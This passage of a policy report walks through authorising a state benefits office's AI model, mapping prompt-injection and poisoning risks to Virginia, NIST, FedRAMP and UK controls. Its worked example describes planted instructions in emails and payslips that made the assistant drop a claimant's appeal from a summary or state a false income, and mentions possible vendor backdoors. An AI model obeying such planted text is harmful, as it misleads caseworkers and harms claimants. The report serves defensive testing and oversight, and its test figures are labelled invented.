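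A phrase like "SI control overlay" could now mean an overlay for AI systems or a set of System and Information Integrity controls such as SI-10. The appendix to EA-225 adds to the confusion by using "superintelligence" in the older sense of a future system far more capable than today's.

The order does not bind Virginia, so the office can keep writing "AI". It should spell out "System and Information Integrity" at first use in the authorisation package and always give control numbers in full. Anyone searching federal sites for new guidance should try both terms, because documents from before the order still use the old one.

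### The Cyber AI Profile

NIST has also been working on a broader document, IR 8596, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), which applies its voluntary Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The framework groups the outcomes an organisation should achieve under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. The profile prioritises these outcomes for organisations that are securing their own AI systems, using AI to defend their networks, or facing attackers who use AI.

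Only the part on securing AI systems applies directly to the assistant, but the part on attackers who use AI is also relevant because an attacker could use a model to write and refine planted instructions.

The profile could help the office's managers see which parts of the work nobody is responsible for. It is less useful to an assessor, because organisations might achieve the same outcome with measures as different as a strict technical limit and a staff notice. Megas and colleagues refer readers to the overlays for implementation, but NIST has not yet written the relevant ones.

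The December 2025 text is a preliminary draft, which drew more than 1,400 comments, according to NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026). NIST held working sessions on revisions in the spring and planned to release a fuller public draft during 2026. The project is now called *Cyber SI Profile*, so a security plan that cites it should include the number IR 8596 and the date of the draft.

### What FedRAMP checks

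FedRAMP affects the benefits office only through its vendor. In August 2025, FedRAMP (2025) began prioritizing AI services that give federal workers a conversational assistant for routine use. To qualify, a provider must offer features such as single sign-on and role-based access, and guarantee that what a model learns from a customer's data stays with that customer unless the customer agrees otherwise. It must also show demand from at least five large agencies or have a recommendation from the federal Chief Information Officers Council. The first service on the priority list was OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise.

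These criteria determine which providers are reviewed first. None of them concerns prompt injection, poisoned data or any other attack on a model. A provider must still meet FedRAMP's ordinary security requirements, which help secure its servers and staff access, but priority status is not evidence that its model resists manipulation.

FedRAMP released consolidated rules in June 2026, and its list of changes up to mid-November shows no AI-specific addition after the priority scheme. Since a change of terms in May, a provider holds a "certification" in one of four classes, A to D, instead of an "authorization" at an impact level. An official could wrongly conclude from the new term that FedRAMP has certified the model's behaviour.

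Since 2 November, each product's page in the FedRAMP marketplace has listed the third-party resources the service relies on, how it uses them and whether those resources are themselves certified. If a company sells an assistant built on another developer's model, the office can quickly check there for the connection.

### What Executive Order 14409 requires

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It orders federal agencies to strengthen the defences of government computer systems and gives CISA 30 days to issue directives for civilian ones. Those directives can set binding requirements for the servers that run a federal AI assistant, but the order sets no requirement for how well a deployed model must resist attack.

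The order's section on frontier models addresses a different danger, the hacking abilities of the models themselves. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are advanced enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing. A government assessment of this kind would measure what a model can do to other systems. A model that is very good at hacking may still obey an instruction hidden in a payslip, so an agency should not accept a vendor's participation as evidence of robustness.

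The order might help with testing because it directs CISA to make cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate", easier for state and local authorities to obtain. The benefits office's testers need the strongest attacking model they can get, so it would be worth asking CISA whether the office qualifies.

### The UK code and the ETSI standard

The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, published in January 2025, lists data poisoning and indirect prompt injection among the risks that set AI apart from other software. Its 13 principles cover a system's life from design to disposal. The code divides duties between developers, who build models, and system operators, who put them into use. The benefits office would be an operator, but it would also take on some of a developer's duties if it fine-tuned the model.

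Several of the code's provisions address gaps in Virginia's rules. Operators are to test a system before deployment, with the developer's support, and the code recommends independent testers with relevant skills. It also recommends that developers log changes to system prompts and repeat security testing after a major update, as they would for a new model. An assessor could check all of these from records. The requirement to design systems that withstand adversarial attacks is much harder to assess, because the code sets no maximum rate of successful attacks.

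Developers who pass model components to others must also publish hashes, so that recipients can verify what they received. This helps an agency that downloads a model, but not the benefits office, which rents one.

ETSI, a European standards body, turned the code into a technical specification, TS 104 223, in 2025, and then into a European Standard, EN 304 223. The ETSI documents keep the 13 principles and most of the substance, so an agency gains little by applying both the code and ETSI's version. ETSI's version suits a contract better because its numbered provisions and dated editions let the office require specific provisions and hold the vendor to a fixed text. Neither version binds a Virginia agency unless the agency writes it into a contract or adopts it as its own rule.

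### Matching the gaps to the standards

In the table, "binding" requirements are mandatory for a Virginia executive agency, and "advisory" requirements are optional. "Draft" covers NIST's January outline, including controls it lists only as candidates.

| Gap | Requirement to borrow | Status | Could an assessor test it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control names prompt injection or poisoning | UK code and ETSI standard: assess AI-specific threats | Advisory | Partly; the risk assessment either covers them or does not |
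| A manipulated assistant can open other households' files | VITA, EA400: no unrestricted access to large volumes of personal data | Binding | Yes, by requesting another case |
| No output filtering | NIST, outline: SI-15 as a candidate | Draft | Yes for recipients and attachments; hardly for prose |
| No adversarial test of the finished system | EA400: review the vendor's red-teaming and track the agency's own | Binding | Only that reports and figures exist |
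| No independent testers | UK code and ETSI standard: use testers with relevant skills | Advisory | Yes, from the contract and their report |
| No pass mark for attacks | Outline: SA-15(1), metrics that the organisation sets | Draft | Yes, once the office chooses the numbers |
| Poisoned pages in the retrieval store | VITA, EA-225: AI-608 on origins and changes | Binding | Yes for the records, but a traceable page can still be false |
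| Poisoned or altered vendor model | EA-225: AI-716; EA400: inventory of third-party components | Binding | Partly; neither would reveal a backdoor |
| Logs that omit what the model read | EA-225: AI-702 on traceability and replay | Binding | Yes, by rebuilding old messages |
| No patch for a manipulated model | EA-225: AI-603 on deactivation | Binding | Yes, with a deadline that the office sets |
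| No new test after a model change | UK code and ETSI standard: treat major updates as new models | Advisory | Yes, by comparing version and test dates |

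## Writing and judging the authorisation package

The benefits office needs two approvals before its assistant can read a real claimant's letter. EA400 requires the state to approve the use of AI for this purpose, and CA-6 requires the agency's own authorising official to accept the risk of the finished system. The state can give its approval before anyone has tested the assistant, so the official can infer very little about security from it.

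### Virginia's approval chain

An agency that wants to develop, buy or start using an AI system must first enter it in the state's AI registry. EA400 then has three sets of reviewers consider the entry in order:

1. the agency's IT representative and its information security officer;
2. VITA and the state's chief information officer, who heads it;
3. the Secretary of Administration, a member of the governor's cabinet.

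The entry must state the system's purpose and whether the AI will make recommendations to a user or decide on its own. The benefits assistant only makes recommendations. Although only caseworkers use it, it counts as an "external" system because it analyses data about individual citizens. Its emails must carry a disclaimer that AI helped to write them. Any attacker who sees the disclaimer can tell that a language model reads the office's mail, so the office can't count on keeping the model's use secret.

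Reviewers consider fairness, public benefit, human oversight, risk, data stewardship, cost and the vendor's warranties. Cybersecurity comes up under risk and warranties, but neither criterion requires the agency to test its own system by attacking it. The agency must also show that AI is the best solution and that it has examined alternatives. Seriously examining alternatives could improve security, since a small program that looks up an income limit, for example, can't follow a planted instruction.

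The agency's next step is COV RAMP, the state's screening of a supplier's security, finances and contract terms. VITA's *AI frequently asked questions (FAQ)* explains that registration comes first so that agencies don't pay to screen a product the state then refuses. But this order means the state approves the use before it has screened the supplier.

The public can generally request registry entries under Virginia's freedom of information law. The law has exemptions for cybersecurity details, and VITA advises agencies to mark sensitive material as they enter it. The office should describe the assistant's purpose in the registry and keep the attack list and test report in the authorisation package.

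The state's Office of Data Governance and Analytics (ODGA) also offers the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, a form for AI systems that process personal information. ODGA tells agencies to complete it before procurement, before deployment and after significant changes, and every year for high-risk systems. The office could use the same list of changes to decide when to repeat this assessment and when to renew authorisation.

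### How the registry has worked

The registry has been a poor guide to the AI that agencies run. The Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), which reviews state agencies for Virginia's legislature, called it "out of date and incomplete" in its *Overview on the Virginia Information Technologies Agency (VITA) and AI* (2025). Some agencies were unsure what to enter, and some had not reported their uses at all. JLARC based this on a few interviews, so it could not say how common unreported uses were.

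VITA had approved 90 of about 182 submitted uses by 31 October 2025, and 112 by JLARC's meeting ten days later, according to Virginia Mercury's *Virginia’s artificial intelligence registry faces transparency challenges, study shows*. VITA did not regularly update the status of the remaining uses, so they were not necessarily stuck or rejected. Agencies also told JLARC that different teams at VITA could answer the same question differently. An agency should therefore get any VITA ruling in writing and include it in the package.

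Part of the trouble was that registration involved two systems. Under VITA's *Archer User Guide* (2025), agencies fill in a form in Archer, save it as a PDF, and upload both the PDF and a link into Planview. The form has fields for the model's algorithm, inputs and outputs, but none for its tools, its permissions or the results of any attack on it. A reviewer could read a complete entry for the benefits assistant without learning that it can send email.

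VITA now lists instructions for a new AI registry, dated October 2026, and its FAQ marks the Archer and Planview registration steps as deprecated. It is too early to tell whether agencies report more fully to the new registry. JLARC may examine reporting again, since its resolution (JLARC, 2026) directs staff to review how the state uses and oversees AI. In the meantime, the authorising official should compare the assistant's registry entry with its boundary diagram and have the office correct any differences.

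### AI embedded in commercial software

Some assistants do not have to go through the approval chain. EA400 exempts AI that defends the state's security systems, research and teaching at public universities, and "AI embedded within standard commercial software products". It does not define the last category, but VITA's FAQ gives examples such as an iPhone, Adobe Photoshop, and online services whose AI users cannot access separately.

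Photoshop is an easy case because it doesn't read claimants' letters or send email. A harder case would be a vendor update to the office's case-management software that automatically summarises incoming letters. Caseworkers couldn't call up the model themselves, so the feature would fit VITA's description of an exempt online service, but it would read strangers' text alongside private records. An agency might also claim the exemption for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the target of EchoLeak, since it comes with ordinary office software. That claim is weaker because users can question Copilot directly.

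The FAQ contradicts itself about AI embedded in standard commercial products. One answer says that agencies need not seek approval for it. Another says that this exemption does not cover systems in production, which would leave almost nothing exempt, since agencies buy software to use it. A third requires agencies to register all AI, including embedded AI. Until VITA settles the matter, an agency should register any embedded AI feature that uses data about people, because an unnecessary entry does far less harm than an unreviewed assistant.

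The exemption in EA400 covers only the approval process. SEC530 has no such exemption, so an official must still authorise the system that contains the feature. Before that, the agency should put these questions to the vendor:

- Which text does the feature read, and can outsiders write any of it?
- What can it open, change or send?
- Can the agency switch it off, and will it stay off after an update?
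- Does the vendor keep the data or train on it?
- Which logs can the agency obtain?

If the vendor can't answer the first two questions, the agency should switch the feature off. VITA does this with Archer, whose AI module the state has not enabled and therefore does not have to register. The agency should check the setting after every major update, because vendors keep adding AI to products that agencies already own.

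### What the package contains

SEC530 restores much of the required evidence that version 9.1 left out. VITA now requires a yearly assessment by independent assessors (CA-2), a plan of action updated at least every 90 days (CA-5), and a penetration test every year and after changes in the environment (CA-8). The penetration test applies to any system that holds Commonwealth data. But VITA marks the enhancements for independent penetration testers and red-team exercises as not applicable, so an agency could meet CA-8 by having its own staff probe the servers without sending the model any hostile input.

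For a language model, the package therefore needs nine parts:

- The boundary diagram shows every path by which text reaches the model and every action the model can request, with the people who can write to each path.
- The attack list gives each attack's path, its goal and the controls that address it.
- Control statements explain how the office meets each control, including what the control does not cover.
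- The test report gives the exact configuration, the attackers' knowledge and effort, and every success.
- Provenance records cover the model's lineage and the source and approver of each policy page.
- The monitoring plan names the events that raise an alarm and the person who responds.
- The shutdown plan says who can switch off which tool, how quickly, and how the work continues without it.
- Supplier commitments are the signed terms, rather than the vendor's brochure.
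- The residual-risk statement describes what can still go wrong, roughly how often, and who would suffer.

Most of these belong in the security plan. The test report is part of the assessment report, and unfixed weaknesses go into the plan of action.

An official who has only an hour to review the package should choose one serious attack and trace it through the documents. If the attack is a planted instruction to email out another household's file, the diagram should show the email path, a control statement should identify the software that checks attachments, the test report should record attempts to get past that software, and the residual-risk statement should list what it can't catch. If any of these is missing, the package is not ready.

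The 2023 text of SEC530 still includes NIST's statement that authorising officials must be federal employees, which VITA can hardly have intended for a state agency.

### Model control statements

The six requirements below, marked -LM for language model, are proposals. No Virginia law or standard contains them, and they bind an agency only if it adopts them. Each extends an existing control, though VITA marks one of those controls, SI-15, as not applicable.

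| Control | Proposed requirement | Parameter | Evidence required | Failing answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SI-2-LM | Treat a new model version as a change that needs testing, and switch off any tool that an attacker has used | Tool off within 1 hour of a credible report | A timed drill and the test results for the current version | "The vendor keeps the model up to date." |
| SI-3-LM | Send harmless planted instructions through every outside channel and record what each layer does | Every 90 days | The planted texts, with the resulting tool calls and alerts | "We scan all attachments for malware." |
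| SI-4-LM | Log everything the model reads and every tool call, and alert staff when the software refuses a call | Alert within 15 minutes; full text kept for 12 months | Staff rebuild five messages that the assessor picks | "The product supports logging." |
| SI-7-LM | Check each policy page against the approved list before the model reads it | At every retrieval | The search program rejects a page that the assessor has altered on a test copy | "Last week's scan found no changes." |
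| SI-10-LM | List every source of text and reduce the session's permissions when outside text is present | One case per session | Staff label every passage in 50 recorded context windows; requests for a second case fail | "We block known attack phrases." |
| SI-15-LM | Have ordinary software compare every email and tool call with the open case before it takes effect | All emails and tool calls | The software refuses 400 wrong calls that testers send it directly | "The system prompt forbids the model to share other people's data." |

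Most of the failing answers could be true, so an assessor might accept them. For example, a vendor that keeps its model up to date may be complying with SI-2 while replacing the version the office tested.

SI-10-LM requires the office to limit what the model can do after reading hostile text, and an assessor can check those limits. It does not require the office to recognise hostile text, because a requirement that nobody can meet encourages false reports.

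The parameters are starting points. The 15-minute alert, for example, is based on the office's workload of 2,000 messages in an eight-hour day. The assistant handles about 60 messages in 15 minutes, and staff could recheck all of them the same afternoon. An agency with 50 messages a day could reasonably allow longer. But no agency should relax the SI-15-LM parameter, because checking only some emails lets an attacker keep trying until one goes unchecked.

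### What an agency can inherit from a supplier

An inherited control is one that a system depends on but another organisation operates. SEC530 allows inherited controls, but the authorising official must accept their use before the system starts operating. The package should list each inherited control with dated evidence from the supplier, because a statement like "the cloud provider handles security" does not identify what the official is being asked to accept.

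| Area | What the supplier can provide | What the office must still do |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings and servers | Physical security, patches and malware scans | Read the supplier's reports and follow up on gaps |
| Model weights | Secure storage, hashes and signature checks | Compare the reported version with the approved one |
| Resistance to planted instructions | A trained model and filters | Test them with its own prompt, documents and tools |
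| Logs | Records of requests to the model | Record retrieved passages, tool calls and approvals |
| Permissions and output checks | Features that the office can configure | Set the limits and test them |
| Policy pages | Storage, if the supplier hosts them | Approve the contents |
| Acceptance of risk | Nothing | Have the authorising official sign |

Agencies are more likely to overstate a system's resistance to planted instructions than anything else, because a vendor's test results may describe the vendor's own finished product rather than the agency's system.

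VITA also makes the data owner, the agency manager responsible for a set of data, accountable for protecting sensitive data regardless of what a custodian does. The vendor becomes a custodian as soon as claimants' letters reach its servers. If the agency neglects its duty to protect data in a hosted system, the state's chief information officer can revoke the agency's permission to host the system on the vendor's servers. The shutdown plan should cover losing that permission as well as an attack.

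CA-3 in SEC530 covers exchanges with cloud services, so the connection to the vendor needs a written agreement. EA400 adds four terms to every contract with an AI vendor. The vendor may not use citizens' personal information to train or improve commercial AI products, and it must follow the state's data-practices law. It must also delete the data within 90 days of the contract's end unless the law requires keeping it, and it may not share the data with affiliates or partners without explicit approval. The office should copy any logs it needs for investigations before the vendor deletes them.

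None of these four terms would reveal a change to the model, so the office has to negotiate its own terms for version numbers, notice of changes, security scan results and permission to test. A small agency may have little bargaining power over a large AI company. If the company refuses, the agency should treat the refusal as a residual risk or as a reason to choose another vendor.

### How exceptions work

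Under version 9.1, an exception to a requirement could last at most one year. VITA's *COV Security Standard Exception Request Form* (2024) keeps the limit and applies it to extensions too. It also requires a plan for reaching compliance, with tasks, dates and the people responsible.

The information security officer submits the request in Archer, where agencies also apply for exceptions to architecture standards such as EA-225. VITA's architects discuss the request with the agency, and the agency head accepts the risks in writing. VITA's security directorate then approves the request, denies it or sends it back. The agency can appeal against a denial to the state's chief information officer. To get an extension, the agency must explain why it missed the original date and why it will meet the new one.

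This process suits a problem that the agency can fix. The benefits office has one, because its vendor's servers are outside the Commonwealth cloud environments that EA-225 requires for non-public data. The office could complete the form like this:

| Heading | The office's answer |
|---|---|
| Description and plan | Use the vendor's servers for ten months, then move to a Commonwealth cloud environment; a dated task list names the staff responsible |
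| Justification | No approved service currently runs a model that passed the office's tests |
| Business impact and risk | Without the exception, caseworkers handle 2,000 messages a day by hand; with it, a break-in at the vendor could expose claimants' data |
| Compensating controls | A separate service for the state, encryption, one case per session, and no training on the data |
| Residual risk | An intruder at the vendor could read any requests stored there |
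| Affected applications | The assistant, the case system and the mail gateway |

Prompt injection doesn't fit the form. If a strict assessor insists that SI-10(6) covers the model, the office would need a plan to prevent all injections within a year, which it can't honestly promise. It would then have to apply for an extension every year and explain why it had missed the date. A better approach is to get VITA's written agreement that SI-10(6) covers only the office's databases. If VITA refuses, the office could commit to something achievable in the plan, such as removing the assistant's email tool by a certain date.

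### The completed package

This example assumes that VITA grants the exception and agrees to this reading of SI-10(6). It also assumes VITA confirms that EA-225's ban on confidential data sets applies only to training data, and that EA400 allows the assistant as long as caseworkers decide every claim. In the example, the Secretary of Administration has approved the registry entry, and the office then submits its package. The results below are invented for illustration.

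| Part | What the office submits | What the official concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary diagram | 12 data flows, checked against 50 recorded context windows | Complete |
| Attack list | 13 attacks, each with a path and controls | Complete |
| Control statements | SEC530 and the six -LM additions | Acceptable; the email filter is not counted as protection against injection |
| Test report | All direct tests passed; two adaptive attacks succeeded | See below |
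| Provenance | Source and approver for every policy page; the vendor names the model's lineage but not every training source | Acceptable, with poisoned training data listed as a residual risk |
| Monitoring plan | Alarms for refused calls, named staff and a daily test | Acceptable |
| Shutdown plan | An administrator switched off the email tool in six minutes; staff worked for a day without the assistant | Acceptable |
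| Supplier commitments | Every term signed except notice of changes to filters | Incomplete |
| Residual risk | "Low" | Sent back |

In the direct tests, testers bypassed the model and sent the surrounding software 400 wrong calls, 100 each for other cases, other recipients, other households' attachments and changed contact details. The software refused them all. No message exceeded the spending limit, and every note saved to a case carried a label showing that an outsider's text had influenced it. None of the 3,000 automated attempts to distort a summary succeeded.

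Two outside specialists then found attacks that worked. In the first, an email from a stranger about a claimant's case made the assistant leave the claimant's appeal out of its summary of the day's correspondence. This attack succeeded in seven of ten repetitions. The office changed the software so that a separate session reads each message and every message stays in the caseworker's queue. The specialists attacked the new arrangement for another week without success.

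In the second case, text planted in a payslip made the assistant state a false monthly income. Separate sessions don't help, because the false statement and the attack come from the same document. Caseworkers saw the payslip beside the summary, but they missed one of 12 such summaries in a trial.

The office argues that this risk is small enough to accept. It expects 5,000 injections a year, of which 0.2%, or ten, succeed. If caseworkers miss one in 12, fewer than one false income figure a year would get through. A trial of 12 is small, and the true share could be as high as about 34% (at 95% confidence), but even that gives

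$$5{,}000 \times 0.002 \times 0.34 \approx 3.4$$

a year, which is below the five that the office had said it could tolerate.

The official rejects the argument. The 0.2% is an average over many attacks, and the specialists have found one that works repeatedly. An applicant who learned of it could pass it on to others, and the office would then face far more than ten successful attacks. Under the rule approved before testing, any repeatable attack that a caseworker misses also blocks approval.

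### The decision

The official authorises the assistant to answer policy questions, summarise letters, save labelled notes and reply to claimants. It may not report income figures. Software replaces any amount of money in a payslip summary with a link to the original document, and the caseworker enters the figure by hand. Testers confirm that the software also catches amounts written as words. The authorisation has these conditions:

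- The vendor signs the missing term on filter changes before launch.
- Replies go only to the claimant's address on record. Caseworkers write to employers, lawyers and everyone else themselves.
- For the first 30 working days, only ten of the 40 caseworkers use the assistant, and staff compare 50 summaries a day with the original letters.
- If that comparison finds a distorted summary that looks deliberate, the office stops all summaries until it has found the cause.
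- Any new model version, tool or source of outside text needs a new decision.
- The authorisation ends after ten months, when the exception for the vendor's servers expires.

The first 30 days produce 1,500 comparisons. If none shows a distortion, the office can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.2% of summaries in that period were distorted. The comparisons would not rule out a later attack, but they would expose a common fault while only a quarter of the staff depend on the assistant.

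The office also rewrites its residual-risk statement, because a rating of "Low" did not tell the official what risk they were accepting. The new version reads, in part: "A letter may mislead the assistant about the case it belongs to. We expect up to ten such letters a year, and caseworkers may not notice all of them. A claimant could wait longer for a correct decision or have to appeal." The office also states that the vendor's model could contain an undetected backdoor, which could distort summaries but could not open a second household's file.

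The official signs that statement, and the unfinished work goes into the plan of action. If any of the 400 direct calls had returned another household's data, the official should have refused authorisation until the office had fixed the software and repeated the whole test.

### Small agencies and useful services

One could reasonably object that few agencies could produce all this, and that claimants suffer while they try. Letters go unanswered for longer, and some staff will paste them into a free chatbot instead, although VITA requires approval for free tools too. The cost also depends little on an agency's size, because a tester needs about as long to attack an assistant that handles 50 messages a day as one that handles 2,000.

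Suppose the package takes 55 working days, with two specialists contributing 30 over three weeks and the agency's own staff contributing 25. If an assistant saves three minutes per message, the benefits office gains about 3,100 working days a year, and the package uses less than 2% of them. An agency with 50 messages a day gains 78 days a year, and the package would use 70% of them, so the objection is largely right for that agency.

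Small agencies should not be exempt, because a leaked address puts a family at the same risk whatever the agency's size. The work required should depend on what the system can do. Systems can be sorted simply by Meta's three properties: whether they read untrustworthy text, whether they reach private data, and whether they change or send something.

| Tier | What the system can do | Example | What the agency prepares |
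|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | At most one of the three | Drafting job advertisements from public rules | One page on purpose, permitted data, vendor terms and how to switch it off |
| 2 | Two of the three, or any system on which staff rely to decide someone's benefits | Summarising letters, with no way to send or save anything | Diagram, control statements, known attacks, logs, and proof that the missing property is really missing |
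| 3 | All three, or any system that decides a claim without a caseworker | The benefits assistant | The full package, with adaptive testing |

Tier 2 needs the second condition because an assistant that only quotes policy pages can still do harm, as the false income limit did. For most tier 2 systems, the crucial evidence is quick to gather. If the agency claims that its summariser can't send email, for example, a tester can check in an afternoon whether the software accepts any call that sends something.

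The tiers apply only to the additions for language models. A tier 1 system that holds Commonwealth data still needs the yearly assessment and penetration test in SEC530, although the agency can keep both short. A vendor's update can move a system up a tier by adding a tool, so the agency should check the tier whenever the product changes.

A small agency can often choose a lower tier by giving up a capability. For example, its assistant could draft replies without having an email tool, and caseworkers could copy the drafts into their own mail program. The agency would avoid the three weeks of adaptive testing and keep much of the saving, but it would have to accept the risk that a hurried caseworker may send a bad draft.

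Agencies could also share the work. JLARC notes that VITA has already made two AI products available to all executive branch agencies, Microsoft's Copilot Chat and the translation service Smartling. VITA could commission one adaptive test of a standard assistant that has case limits and output checks built in, and let agencies inherit the result. Each agency would then test only its own documents, permissions and connections.

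An agency can reduce delay more easily than cost, because it doesn't have to launch everything at once. The benefits office could have launched the part that answers caseworkers' policy questions as a tier 2 system within a few weeks, while the specialists were still running test attacks on the part that reads claimants' mail.
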